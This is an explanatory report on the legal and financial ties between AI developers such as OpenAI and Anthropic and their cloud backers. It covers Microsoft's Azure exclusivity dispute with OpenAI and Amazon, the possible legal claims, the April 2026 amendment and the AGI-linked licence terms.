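# Legal disputes between AI developers and their cloud providers and investors, and what they show about who governs the developers

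## How frontier developers came to depend on their cloud providers and investors

A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best-known ones that started outside a larger technology company are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both rent much of their computing from cloud providers, which run data centres and sell access to them over the internet, and some of these providers also own stakes in them. Microsoft is OpenAI's longest-standing large backer (a firm that supplies a developer with capital, computing or both), while Amazon and Google are Anthropic's.

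Developers' contracts with their cloud providers and investors settle matters that a company would usually decide alone, such as where it may sell a model and who else may use it. Developers, backers and outsiders have fought over these arrangements, or threatened to, in court, before regulators and in the press. The outcomes affect who can decide what a developer builds, sells, delays or stops.

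### Why a young company could not pay for its own computing

A model costs money to train and to serve. Training adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers using an enormous body of text, and it runs on many specialised chips working in parallel. Serving, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model each time a user sends a request, so its cost grows with use.

The best public account of the early arrangements is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority. It cites an April 2024 interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said models then in training cost close to $1 billion each and that he expected models to cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. One cloud provider wrote in an internal document that the quality of results was "mostly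 constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources".

Besides money, developers needed buildings, electricity, cooling and fast networks between chips to train frontier models, and in 2023 some reportedly waited months for servers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design their own AI chips, which developers can only rent through the designer's cloud. Few firms could provide this infrastructure because it required so much spending. Microsoft's capital expenditure reached $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024, more than the $13.75 billion it had reportedly put into OpenAI since 2019.

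By 2026 the shortage of cash had eased, at least at Anthropic. The company had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for its stock market listing, reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The commentary puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times that cash. A developer in this position can find new investors more easily than it can find another supplier with enough chips.

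### Investor, supplier, reseller and rival

The four roles grew out of one bargain, in which the cloud provider invested in the developer and the developer promised to spend a large part of the money on that provider's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending. By late 2024 Google had reportedly invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. The provider thus held a stake in the developer and could expect the cash back as sales. If the developer failed, the provider would still have the servers. One provider reasoned in an internal document that it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

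In internal documents, several of the companies seem to have treated the investment and the cloud contract as linked, and one put the cloud commitment first in its list of reasons for the partnership. At least one provider, however, has said publicly that these were separate decisions by separate teams.

The providers resold the developers' models because they already had business customers who wanted AI models. They were also the developers' rivals, though they did not all view the rivalry the same way. One described its partnership as a bridge to use until its own model became competitive. Executives at another agreed that it made little sense to pay twice for generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. In January 2025, FTC staff noted that all three providers (Microsoft, Amazon and Google) were developing their own AI models.

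### The Microsoft and OpenAI agreements

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a "capped-profit" structure that let investors earn a limited return. According to Contrary Research, Microsoft first invested later that year. Four key agreements between the two companies followed.

- **July 2019:** Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.
- **January 2023:** The companies extended the partnership and reaffirmed that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services (an API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model).
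- **October 2025:** Microsoft backed OpenAI's corporate restructuring and came out with a stake of roughly 27 percent, valued at about $135 billion, while OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.
- **April 2026:** The companies freed OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud, made Microsoft's licence to its technology non-exclusive and put a ceiling on the share of revenue that OpenAI pays to Microsoft.

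SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates the first deal to June 2019 and cloud exclusivity to 2023, but the FTC report quotes OpenAI's announcement of 22 July 2019, which already includes the exclusive arrangement. SiliconANGLE also counts the April 2026 amendment as at least the third since the start of 2025, a high rate of revision for a contract on which both companies have built their plans.

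The two most recent announcements show Microsoft losing powers to restrict OpenAI while gaining firmer claims to payment. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it take OpenAI's computing business before anyone else could, in the same agreement that contained the $250 billion order (Microsoft, 2025). Six months later, it gave up exclusivity and said that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 regardless of technological progress (Microsoft, 2026). The earlier terms had tied those payments to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

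Cloud providers now also depend on the developers. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports, from the company's filing, that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue.

### Anthropic's backers

Anthropic has spread its dependence over more firms. Amazon began investing in 2023 and is also a major supplier. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud, through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google held about 14 percent of the company in June 2026. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google had promised up to $40 billion more in April, $30 billion of it dependent on milestones. SpaceX, which trains the competing Grok models, became a supplier in May 2026.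 It told investors in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either side could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### The four legal ties

A backer can hold shares in a developer and also have a computing contract, a licence and a resale agreement with it. Each gives the backer different rights to enforce, and a backer with all four can lose one without losing the others.

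Shareholders are entitled to a portion of any money the company distributes or is sold for, but they can vote for directors only if their class of shares has votes, and many backers' shares do not. Amazon's holding in Anthropic, which Nolan puts at about $74 billion on paper in the spring of 2026, consisted of nonvoting preferred stock and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Backers may also accept limits on the size of their stakes. Amazon's is capped at 12 percent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), and Google's is capped at 15 percent.

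A computing contract entitles the developer to use machines and the provider to be paid. It usually contains a purchase commitment, a promise to buy a stated amount over a period. The contract gives the provider no votes, but the terms on which the provider may suspend or end supply can matter more than votes to a developer that cannot run its product without the machines. A computing contract can also make the provider a lender. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent for chips, and Rijo reports that the interest, normally 9 percent a year, rises to 13 percent on notes issued during what the agreement calls a Breach Period.

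An intellectual property (IP) licence is permission to use a developer's models, code or research methods without owning them. Its holder can insist on access to whatever the licence covers and can build products on it. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is the broadest publicly known. Under the October 2025 terms, it covered models and products through 2032, with separate and shorter rights to confidential research methods. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". A licence of this kind protects Microsoft if it loses OpenAI as a partner, but does not let it order OpenAI to train or withdraw a model.

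A resale agreement lets the cloud provider offer the developer's models to its own customers and keep part of the proceeds. It can also restrict how the developer releases its models. FTC staff found at least one partnership whose terms effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud, and from keeping a substantially better version for its own service. Such agreements matter more as sales through them grow. According to EconoTimes, cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

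Cloud providers and investors can also gain information through these relationships. At least one provider could see how many customers its partner's own API had, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. For an investor that also competes with the developer, this information may be as valuable as the financial return.

### Control rights and claims to money

A control right is a legal power to make, approve or block a decision. A claim to money is a right to be paid dividends, interest or a revenue share, which is a fixed percentage of one partner's sales. In these companies, a large stake does not amount to control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure that separates the two kinds of right almost completely. Class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, carry the same economic rights as ordinary stock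 but no votes, except where the law requires them. Three other classes carry votes but no economic rights. A trust holds one, a company belonging to the founders will hold another, and employees other than the founders will receive the third, which carries votes only on certain limited matters.

A partner can also gain control through a contract, without owning shares. If a developer agrees to supply a product through only one partner, that partner can block a sale to anyone else. Rights to advise the developer or to hear of important decisions in advance are weaker, because the developer does not have to follow the advice. FTC staff found such rights in at least one partnership and noted that the companies used them to varying degrees. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three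 years.

A developer's legal form determines whose interests its directors must weigh when a backer presses them. Both OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Anthropic says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors legal room to turn down a profitable course but does not specify when they should.

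A different safeguard is a nonprofit parent, an organisation without shareholders that owns part of a for-profit company, appoints its directors, or both, and must use its assets for its founding purpose. OpenAI has one, the OpenAI Foundation, which Microsoft listed among the company's owners in October 2025. Because a nonprofit's assets are committed to a purpose, critics can argue that a deal with a backer misused them, which they could not argue about an ordinary company.

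### Kinds of dispute and the evidence they leave

A reported threat to sue is the weakest kind of evidence. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action over a $50 billion deal between OpenAI and Amazon, and most other coverage relies on that one story. Reuters repeated it in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026), but said it could not immediately verify the report, which cited unnamed sources. Such a story is reasonable evidence that somebody close to the dispute wanted it known, but poor evidence of what the contract requires, because people who talk to reporters during negotiations have their own motives for doing so.

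A lawsuit, such as Elon Musk's against OpenAI and Microsoft, puts a complaint signed by a lawyer on the public record. The complaint contains only allegations, but if the case gets past its early stages, each side can force the other to produce documents and testify under oath, and some of that material becomes public. Court papers can also reveal deal terms that have little to do with the dispute. Nolan notes that court documents confirmed the size of Google's stake in Anthropic and the cap on it.

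In arbitration, a private adjudicator whom the parties have agreed to accept decides their dispute. Hearings and rulings are normally confidential, so outsiders may never learn of an arbitration unless a company has to tell its shareholders or asks a court to enforce the ruling. A lack of public lawsuits therefore does not show that partners have no disputes.

A regulator can compel companies to hand over documents without a lawsuit, as the FTC did in January 2024 when it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic. The resulting report is strong evidence that certain terms existed but weaker evidence of who agreed to them, because FTC staff had to anonymise or redact much of what they quoted. Staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a clause. They made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and the companies' answers stop in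 September 2024, before the two most recent revisions of the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI.

Most of the contracts remain secret. The main public source for the current terms between Microsoft and OpenAI is a short list of points that both companies published on the same day in the same wording (OpenAI, 2026). Such lists are reliable evidence of what the parties chose to announce, but they omit definitions, remedies and exceptions, where contract disputes usually start. OpenAI's filing for a stock market listing, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, was confidential, so it did not make any contracts public.

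Anthropic's public filing of October 2026 included 33 exhibits, among them financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Rijo found that large parts of the commercial agreements were redacted, including chip prices and the revenue targets that Google's money depends on. US securities rules allow a company to withhold details that it treats as confidential and judges not to be material. Suppliers' filings fill some of the gaps. Cape Fear Advisors points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that these filings give the price of the SpaceX contract but include the larger Google and Amazon deals only in bigger totals.

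Published figures for Anthropic's computing bill vary by source and by what they include. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives at least $269 billion owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion for future computing and infrastructure leases. A month before the public filing, Almazora had reported $518 billion. Mowshowitz gives the highest figure, $800 billion.

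## Exclusive cloud rights: Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon in 2026

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had an exclusivity clause that required OpenAI to offer its API only on Azure. In February 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced a joint product that may have broken this clause, depending on how one reads a few words that the companies have never publicly defined.

### What OpenAI had promised Azure

Microsoft was once the exclusive cloud provider for all of OpenAI's computing, but by the autumn of 2025 its exclusivity covered only the API. That January, Microsoft (2025) had said that the API was "exclusive to Azure" and also "runs on Azure". The first promise determines which cloud company may sell access to the models, and the second determines whose machines run them and who earns money from those machines.

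The October 2025 agreement let OpenAI develop some products jointly with other companies, which, according to GeekWire, it could not do before. API products from these collaborations had to stay on Azure, while non-API products could run on any cloud. Microsoft and OpenAI did not publish a definition of either kind. The one exception they published let OpenAI give US national security customers API access on any cloud. They also said that API exclusivity would last until AGI. On its quarterly investor call that month, Microsoft gave the end point as AGI or 2030 (*Earnings Call Transcript*).

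### The Amazon deal of 27 February 2026

Amazon's $50 billion commitment to OpenAI is an investment, though the press later described it as a cloud deal. BTW Media separates it from two other commitments the companies announced the same day. One concerned joint products. In the other, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract for computing from AWS.

Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI by the end of March and $35 billion later. According to securities filings read by GeekWire, Amazon may buy the remaining shares at any time, but must buy them only if OpenAI either lists on the stock market or reaches a milestone whose definition the companies redacted. Amazon disclosed that this obligation lapses if it has not invested the money by 31 December 2028, or earlier in certain circumstances. The obligation also ends if the Joint Collaboration Agreement,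 the unpublished contract covering the companies' joint products, is terminated. A rival able to stop the joint work might therefore also have put the $35 billion at risk.

OpenAI (2026) described two main products. The first, Frontier, is a platform on which businesses build and manage teams of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step work with other software. AWS became Frontier's exclusive third-party cloud distributor. The second was the Stateful Runtime Environment, which OpenAI and Amazon would build together to run on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models and applications. A stateful service keeps memory and context between requests instead of treating each one separately, as a stateless service does. OpenAI also agreed to adapt models for Amazon's own customer-facing applications.

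Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement on the same day. They said that nothing in the Amazon announcement changed their October terms and that they had "always contemplated" collaborations of this kind. They also said that Azure remained the exclusive cloud provider of *stateless* OpenAI APIs and would host "any stateless API calls to OpenAI models that result from a collaboration" with a third party, including Amazon. The word "stateless" does not appear in the October summary. They said Azure would also continue to host Frontier and OpenAI's other first-party products.

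Under the October wording, a stateful API (one that remembers earlier requests) would have to run on Azure if OpenAI built it with a third party, because it is still an API. The February wording apparently allows it to run elsewhere. Since both companies said that the terms had not changed, either the full contract already contained the narrower rule or the February statement described only part of it.

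Reporters also disagreed about who would run Frontier for customers who bought it from Amazon. GeekWire understood that Azure would host the platform and that Amazon would only distribute it. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Bedrock would serve those customers, and Azure would serve customers who bought directly from OpenAI.

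### One request, step by step

VentureBeat explains that a language model keeps nothing from one request to the next unless the developer sends it the earlier conversation again. A chatbot appears to remember because its software resends the whole conversation with every new message, as Tom's Hardware pointed out when writing about this dispute. Programmers who use a stateless API have to build that software themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) lists what this involves: storing state, calling tools, handling errors and resuming long tasks safely. The new runtime would do these jobs for them.

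Suppose that a retailer keeps its order records on AWS and wants an agent to handle a refund. The companies' descriptions suggest roughly this sequence:

1. The retailer's software passes the customer's complaint to the runtime in Bedrock.
2. The runtime looks up what it has stored about the case, including earlier messages, results from tools and the limits on what the agent may do. This record stays in the retailer's own AWS environment.
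3. The runtime combines the complaint, the relevant history and a list of available tools into one block of text and sends it to an OpenAI model.
4. The model processes the text and returns an output, such as a request to look up the order. It retains nothing.
5. The runtime checks the agent's permissions, queries the order records and stores the result.
6. The runtime sends the model a new and longer block of text. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes or needs a person's approval.

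Microsoft's exclusivity might have applied at two points. In step 1, the retailer's software calls the runtime. That call is stateful, since the runtime remembers the case, but many programmers would describe the interface as an API. In step 3, the runtime calls the model. That call is stateless in the ordinary engineering sense, because the text contains everything the model needs, but the retailer neither makes the call nor sees it. To sell the runtime on AWS with the model running there too, OpenAI had to be right that the runtime was not an API product and that its internal calls to the model were not stateless API calls.

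The disagreement was over where the model would run in step 3. Where the agent's memory was stored mattered less than the words "stateless" and "stateful" suggest. Businesses could already keep an agent's memory on AWS and send each request to OpenAI's API, and Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, told Stratechery in April 2026 that some did. Microsoft had no reason to object, because Azure hosted that API. If the new runtime also sent its text to a model on Azure, Microsoft would keep what the joint statement promised, but if the model ran on AWS, Azure would receive no calls. Scott Bickley, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, raised the first possibility about Frontier in Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026), noting that Microsoft would then earn money from the use.

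The available evidence suggests that the models would have run on AWS. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AWS deal may undermine Microsoft's Azure exclusivity rights*, which summarises reporting by The Information, describes a runtime that would run OpenAI's models entirely on Amazon's infrastructure. Stratechery interviewed Garman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the Friday before the April amendment. Garman said that the models would run partly on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and partly on GPUs, the chips that most AI companies use, and that customers' data would stay inside the Bedrock environment. By then OpenAI probably knew that an amendment was close, so the interview is weaker evidence of what it would have launched without one. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents for OpenAI (Preview)* describes the product that AWS now offers, which runs the model inside AWS and keeps the memory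 and tools there too.

### How each side could read the contract

OpenAI's best argument is that the customer buys a larger product than access to a model. Turner, in *Microsoft, Amazon Clash Over OpenAI Cloud Rights*, reports OpenAI's position that it may build new products with third parties as long as it does not cross the "red line" of offering them primarily as an API. A business that pays for the runtime gets an agent with memory, permissions and tools, and according to The Decoder, AWS did not plan to sell direct access to the models. The call in step 3 would then be an internal part of the product. Altman gave Stratechery a technical reason for this view. He no longer thought of the model as entirely separable from the "harness", the software around it that runs tools and manages context, and OpenAI partly trains the two together.

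The October agreement supports this reading. It allowed OpenAI to run non-API products on any cloud, but any product that uses a language model has to send text to the model and get text back. If every such exchange had to run on Azure, the permission would cover little more than the parts of a product that don't use AI.

Microsoft's best argument is that the product still depends on stateless calls. According to TechSpot, the company considered it practically impossible to build a working enterprise system of this scale without them. In their joint statement, Microsoft and OpenAI had assigned to Azure any stateless calls that resulted from work with Amazon, with no exception for calls hidden inside a product. If adding memory were enough to avoid the clause, another cloud provider could do the same, and Microsoft's exclusive right would shrink to customers who did not want memory. OpenAI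 itself was telling the market that stateful environments were the next generation of how people would use its models. Microsoft could also cite the national security exception as evidence that the parties knew how to exempt a type of API use from Azure exclusivity when they wanted to.

Taken to its limit, each argument makes the other side's clause almost worthless, which courts try to avoid when interpreting contracts. A test based on what the customer mainly buys would leave both clauses with some effect, and it is close to OpenAI's red line. OpenAI therefore seems to have the better case on the October wording alone. The February statement helps Microsoft more because it covers calls as well as products, and OpenAI joined in making it. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* treats the runtime as outside Microsoft's right but also reports that Azure would host stateless calls arising from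 the Amazon collaboration. Both claims can be true only if the runtime's calls to the model went to Azure or did not count as API calls.

### The threat of March 2026

The Financial Times reported on 18 March that Microsoft might sue both OpenAI and Amazon. Most of what is publicly known about the threat comes from the story's unnamed sources. According to Reuters' summary of the story, Microsoft executives doubted that the plan could work and thought it went against "the spirit, if not the letter" of the contract, and the companies were trying to settle the matter before Frontier launched. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said "We know our contract" and "We will sue them if they breach it."

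OpenAI's account also came from an anonymous source. Particle News, which condenses coverage from several outlets, reports that a person familiar with OpenAI's position denied that the arrangement gave backdoor access to its stateless models. Another source suggested that Microsoft might hesitate to sue while regulators in the US, the UK and the EU were examining its cloud licensing.

Microsoft's only on-the-record comment was a single sentence saying it was confident that OpenAI "understands and respects the importance of living up to [its] legal ...", as quoted in Business Today's *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal* (2026). In that sentence, Microsoft did not mention Amazon or accuse anyone of a breach. TechSpot noted that Microsoft did not deny considering a suit, and The Decoder read the wording as a warning.

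The executives' anonymous remarks are more cautious than they first sound. They threatened to sue only if there was a breach, and Frontier had not yet launched on AWS. By saying "the spirit, if not the letter", they came close to admitting that the contract's wording might not be enough. They would have had little reason to mention its spirit if it contained a plainly worded prohibition, although they may simply have been speaking loosely.

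An internal Amazon memo reported in the same coverage may be more useful as evidence. In it, according to Particle News, Amazon told staff to say that the runtime was "powered by" OpenAI or "integrates with" it, and to avoid wording that implied direct access to the models. The joint statement had reserved for Azure the stateless APIs that "provide access to" OpenAI's models, so Amazon seems to have been avoiding that phrase. Microsoft's lawyers could have presented the memo as an attempt to disguise the product, and Amazon's could have answered that the company was telling its sales staff to stay within the contract.

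### The claims Microsoft could have brought

Microsoft never filed a complaint, so nobody outside the companies knows what legal theory it would have used. The companies have not published the full contract, and the public summaries do not identify the governing state law. Three claims fit the reported facts: breach of contract, breach of the implied duty of good faith, and interference with contract. The rules below are common to most US states, with differences noted where they matter.

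**Breach of contract** would have been the main claim against OpenAI. Microsoft would have needed to show that OpenAI had a duty, failed to perform it and caused a loss. A court would have begun with the contract's definitions, and a clear definition of "API" might have ended the case quickly. If the wording was ambiguous, the judge could have considered evidence outside the contract, such as the February statement and drafts from the 2025 negotiations. Bickley described the agreement as "quite convoluted" and thought its unclear boundaries were "likely by design". If he is right, the drafts might have shown only that both sides knew the boundaries were unclear and chose to leave them that way.

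Timing would also have made it difficult for Microsoft to sue in March. A party can usually sue before a breach only if the other side has made clear that it will not perform, and OpenAI was saying that it would honour the contract and that the new product complied with it. Microsoft could instead have asked for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on what the contract means without any award of money. That would have suited a dispute over definitions, but the court might have ruled that OpenAI could offer similar products through any other cloud provider.

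Microsoft could also have based an objection on its exclusive licence. In February it still held what the joint statement called its "exclusive license and access to intellectual property" across OpenAI's models and products. Amazon would have needed some permission from OpenAI to run OpenAI's models on Amazon chips and adapt them for Amazon applications, and Microsoft could have argued that the exclusive licence prevented OpenAI from granting it. The strength of that argument would have depended on what "exclusive" covered, and the companies had also said that the October agreement contemplated collaborations such as this one.

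**Breach of the implied duty of good faith** is the legal form of the "spirit" argument. In most US states, every contract contains an unwritten duty not to deprive the other party of the benefit of the bargain. Microsoft could have argued that OpenAI breached this duty by relabelling access to its models as a runtime. But courts use the duty to fill gaps in a contract, not to override its terms. If the contract allowed the runtime as a non-API product, OpenAI was entitled to sell it even if the sale hurt Azure. If the contract prohibited it, Microsoft already had an ordinary breach claim. The duty would have mattered only if the contract was silent about a product that contains model calls but does not sell them separately. A judge would have been slow to find such a gap and fill it in Microsoft's favour, because two large companies with expert lawyers had renegotiated the agreement only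 months earlier.

Microsoft's claim against Amazon would have been **interference with contract**, since Amazon had made no promise to Microsoft. A plaintiff usually has to prove that the defendant knew about the contract and intentionally caused the other party to break it. Amazon would have struggled to deny knowing about the exclusivity, because Microsoft and OpenAI had published an outline of it and Amazon's memo suggests that it had studied the wording. New York requires an actual breach, while California can also allow a claim for serious disruption of the contract. In either state, a finding that OpenAI had complied would have greatly weakened the claim. Amazon could also have cited the joint statement, in which Microsoft said it was "excited to see" what the two companies would build.

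Suing Amazon would still have given Microsoft access to Amazon's documents on the design of the runtime and allowed it to ask for an order against the company that ran the machines.

On the public evidence, the breach claim was credible but uncertain, and the other two claims were weaker because both largely depended on it. Garman's account suggests that Microsoft was right about where the models would run. The published texts are not enough to determine whether the contract prohibited that.

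### What damages and an injunction would have done

Damages for breach of contract aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Microsoft would have had to estimate how much Azure business it lost to the runtime and the profit that business would have produced. CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI* reports, based on Microsoft's annual report, that commercial agreements with OpenAI brought the company $24.1 billion in revenue in fiscal year 2026. That figure is far above any plausible claim for a single year, because it combines Azure services and revenue-share payments, and most of it had nothing to do with agents on AWS.

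Several facts would have reduced any damages award. Microsoft was already entitled to a share of what OpenAI earned through other cloud providers, as both companies had confirmed in February, and a court would have subtracted those payments from the loss. The exclusivity would also have ended by 2030 at the latest. Courts require reasonably certain proof of lost profits, which is hard to provide for a product without a sales history. Commercial contracts often limit damages or exclude lost profits, but the public doesn't know whether this one did.

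An award of damages would have left OpenAI free to sell the runtime and pay for the breach, which it might have done if AWS customers were valuable enough. An injunction, a court order requiring or forbidding an action, would have removed that option. To get one before trial, Microsoft would have had to show that it was likely to win and that it would suffer harm that money could not repair. The judge would also have weighed the hardship to the other side and the public interest.

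Bickley expected businesses that built their processes on the AWS version to find it difficult to move away later. His warning to customers would have helped Microsoft argue irreparable harm because, if he was right, Azure might never have recovered the customers it lost during a long case. OpenAI could have replied that Microsoft would be collecting its share of the revenue throughout the case, and that money could compensate for a loss measurable as a percentage.

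A judge could also have issued a narrower order, allowing the runtime on AWS but requiring it to send its model calls to Azure. Customers would still have got their product, but Amazon would have lost the work for its Trainium chips. Text from customers' records would also have left AWS at every step 3, undercutting the promise to keep data inside the customers' own environment.

A full injunction could have cost OpenAI much more than the sales of one product. It might have ended the collaboration agreement with Amazon and, with it, the $35 billion commitment, though the conditions for ending that agreement are secret. It would also have prevented OpenAI from giving Amazon what it had promised, and Amazon might then have had a claim against OpenAI. Turner and Business Today noted that a lawsuit could complicate OpenAI's plans for a stock market listing, one of two events that could compel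 Amazon to invest. The threat of an early injunction therefore gave Microsoft considerable bargaining power, even though its claim was uncertain.

Amazon and OpenAI had planned for such risks in their own investment contract. GeekWire found that the contract lets each company ask a court to make the other carry out its obligations, and caps damages at the amount Amazon has not yet invested.

### The April 2026 amendment

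On 27 April Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms that had caused the dispute. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider, whether or not they are APIs and whether or not calls to them are stateless. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI could also sell through Google if the two companies reached a deal. Microsoft's licence is also now non-exclusive, which removes its other possible ground for objecting to Amazon's use of the models.

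Microsoft kept the right to have OpenAI's products offered first on Azure, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities", as the two companies put it. Read literally, the exception applies only when Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support a product. If Microsoft was willing but not yet able, OpenAI might have to wait. If Microsoft was able but declined, OpenAI would still have to release the product on Azure first. The parties may have meant "or", or the full contract may define the exception better and set deadlines. The published sentence also does not specify how long Azure's lead must last. A lead of several months would let Microsoft influence when customers of other clouds get a new model, while a lead of one hour would give it almost no power.

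Microsoft gave up the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, which had been one of Azure's advantages over AWS and Google. In return, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), it stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products that it resells. OpenAI gave up that income, accepted the Azure-first rule and agreed to payments that no longer depend on technological progress. According to Stratechery, exclusivity had been hurting Microsoft's own investment, because many businesses wanted to use models on the cloud they already had. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2026), thought the change might also distract regulators who were worried about lock-in. Amazon gained the most, because the amendment removed the main contractual obstacle to its product, even though Amazon was not a party to it and made no public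 concession to Microsoft.

### Whether the dispute has reopened

AWS and OpenAI announced the joint product, Bedrock Managed Agents, one day after the amendment. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI was offering it exclusively with Amazon. This seems to conflict with a rule that OpenAI's products ship first on Azure. The companies may regard it as an AWS product that uses OpenAI's models, and Garman said customers would go to AWS for support. It is also possible that Microsoft agreed to the launch as part of the settlement, or declined to support an equivalent. None of the companies has publicly said which explanation is correct, and Microsoft has not publicly objected.

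BTW Media found no court filing or ruling in the dispute, and cautioned that the short April announcement does not prove that the companies resolved every private disagreement. CBS News reported that OpenAI has since filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Under the terms that GeekWire read, OpenAI can now trigger the second part of Amazon's investment by notifying Amazon of the filing. Amazon must then buy all the remaining shares no later than five business days after OpenAI files publicly.

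ChatGPT users sued Microsoft over the old exclusivity, alleging that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Azure's computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the case to arbitration. The complaint concerns the years when OpenAI had to buy its computing from Microsoft and does not challenge the April terms.

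## Model licences and payments that depended on AGI

The April 2026 amendment ended Azure's exclusivity but let Microsoft keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products. Until then, parts of that licence and OpenAI's revenue-share payments had depended on when OpenAI achieved AGI. These terms, known as the AGI clause, gave OpenAI a possible way out of its obligations and Microsoft a strong reason to get rid of them.

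### What the licence covers

In January 2025, Microsoft said its licence gave it rights to OpenAI's IP, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products like Copilot, its AI assistant. The October 2025 agreement split that IP into two categories and set a different end date for Microsoft's rights to each.

Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032. They appear to include everything needed to run a finished model: its architecture (how its calculations are arranged), its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the inference code that runs it and the fine-tuning code that adapts it to a particular job. Microsoft also kept its rights to intellectual property related to data-centre hardware and software.

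The second category is research IP, which Microsoft and OpenAI defined as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. It also includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. Microsoft's rights to research IP were to last through 2030 or until a panel of experts verified AGI, whichever came first.

The two categories are hard to separate because every model has weights, including internal ones. Lockwood, in notes on the October terms, calls the distinction unclear. The terms most likely put the weights of a released model in the first category and a model that OpenAI keeps for its own staff in the second. If so, OpenAI can affect what Microsoft receives by choosing what to release. For example, if OpenAI trained a model in 2031 to help its own researchers and never sold it, Microsoft could not demand it, because Microsoft's research rights would have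 expired. If OpenAI then put the model into ChatGPT, Microsoft could use it until the end of 2032.

The October terms excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from the licence. The licence covered models developed after AGI, but only "with appropriate safety guardrails", and the companies did not say publicly who decides what is appropriate. If OpenAI decides, it could hold back a model it considered dangerous, but Microsoft could challenge the delay in court if the contract sets an objective standard. The companies' April 2026 summary repeats the 2032 date without mentioning guardrails.

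Microsoft's exclusive licence also seems to have limited what OpenAI could give away. The October terms allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the models met "requisite capability criteria", whereas a company does not normally need a partner's permission to publish its own work. Neither company has published the criteria or said whether they still apply now that the licence is non-exclusive.

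### Why weights matter more than shares

If OpenAI and Microsoft stopped working together, Microsoft would still own its stake of roughly 27 percent, but it could not use the shares to keep Copilot running. With the weights, the inference code and its own data centres, it could continue serving OpenAI's models without OpenAI's help, and it could adapt them with the fine-tuning code it has.

The licence would also protect Microsoft better than its shares would if OpenAI failed. In a US bankruptcy, shareholders receive money only after creditors, and often receive none. The holder of an IP licence can usually keep using what it has licensed, even if the bankrupt company tries to cancel the contract, as long as it keeps paying any royalties due.

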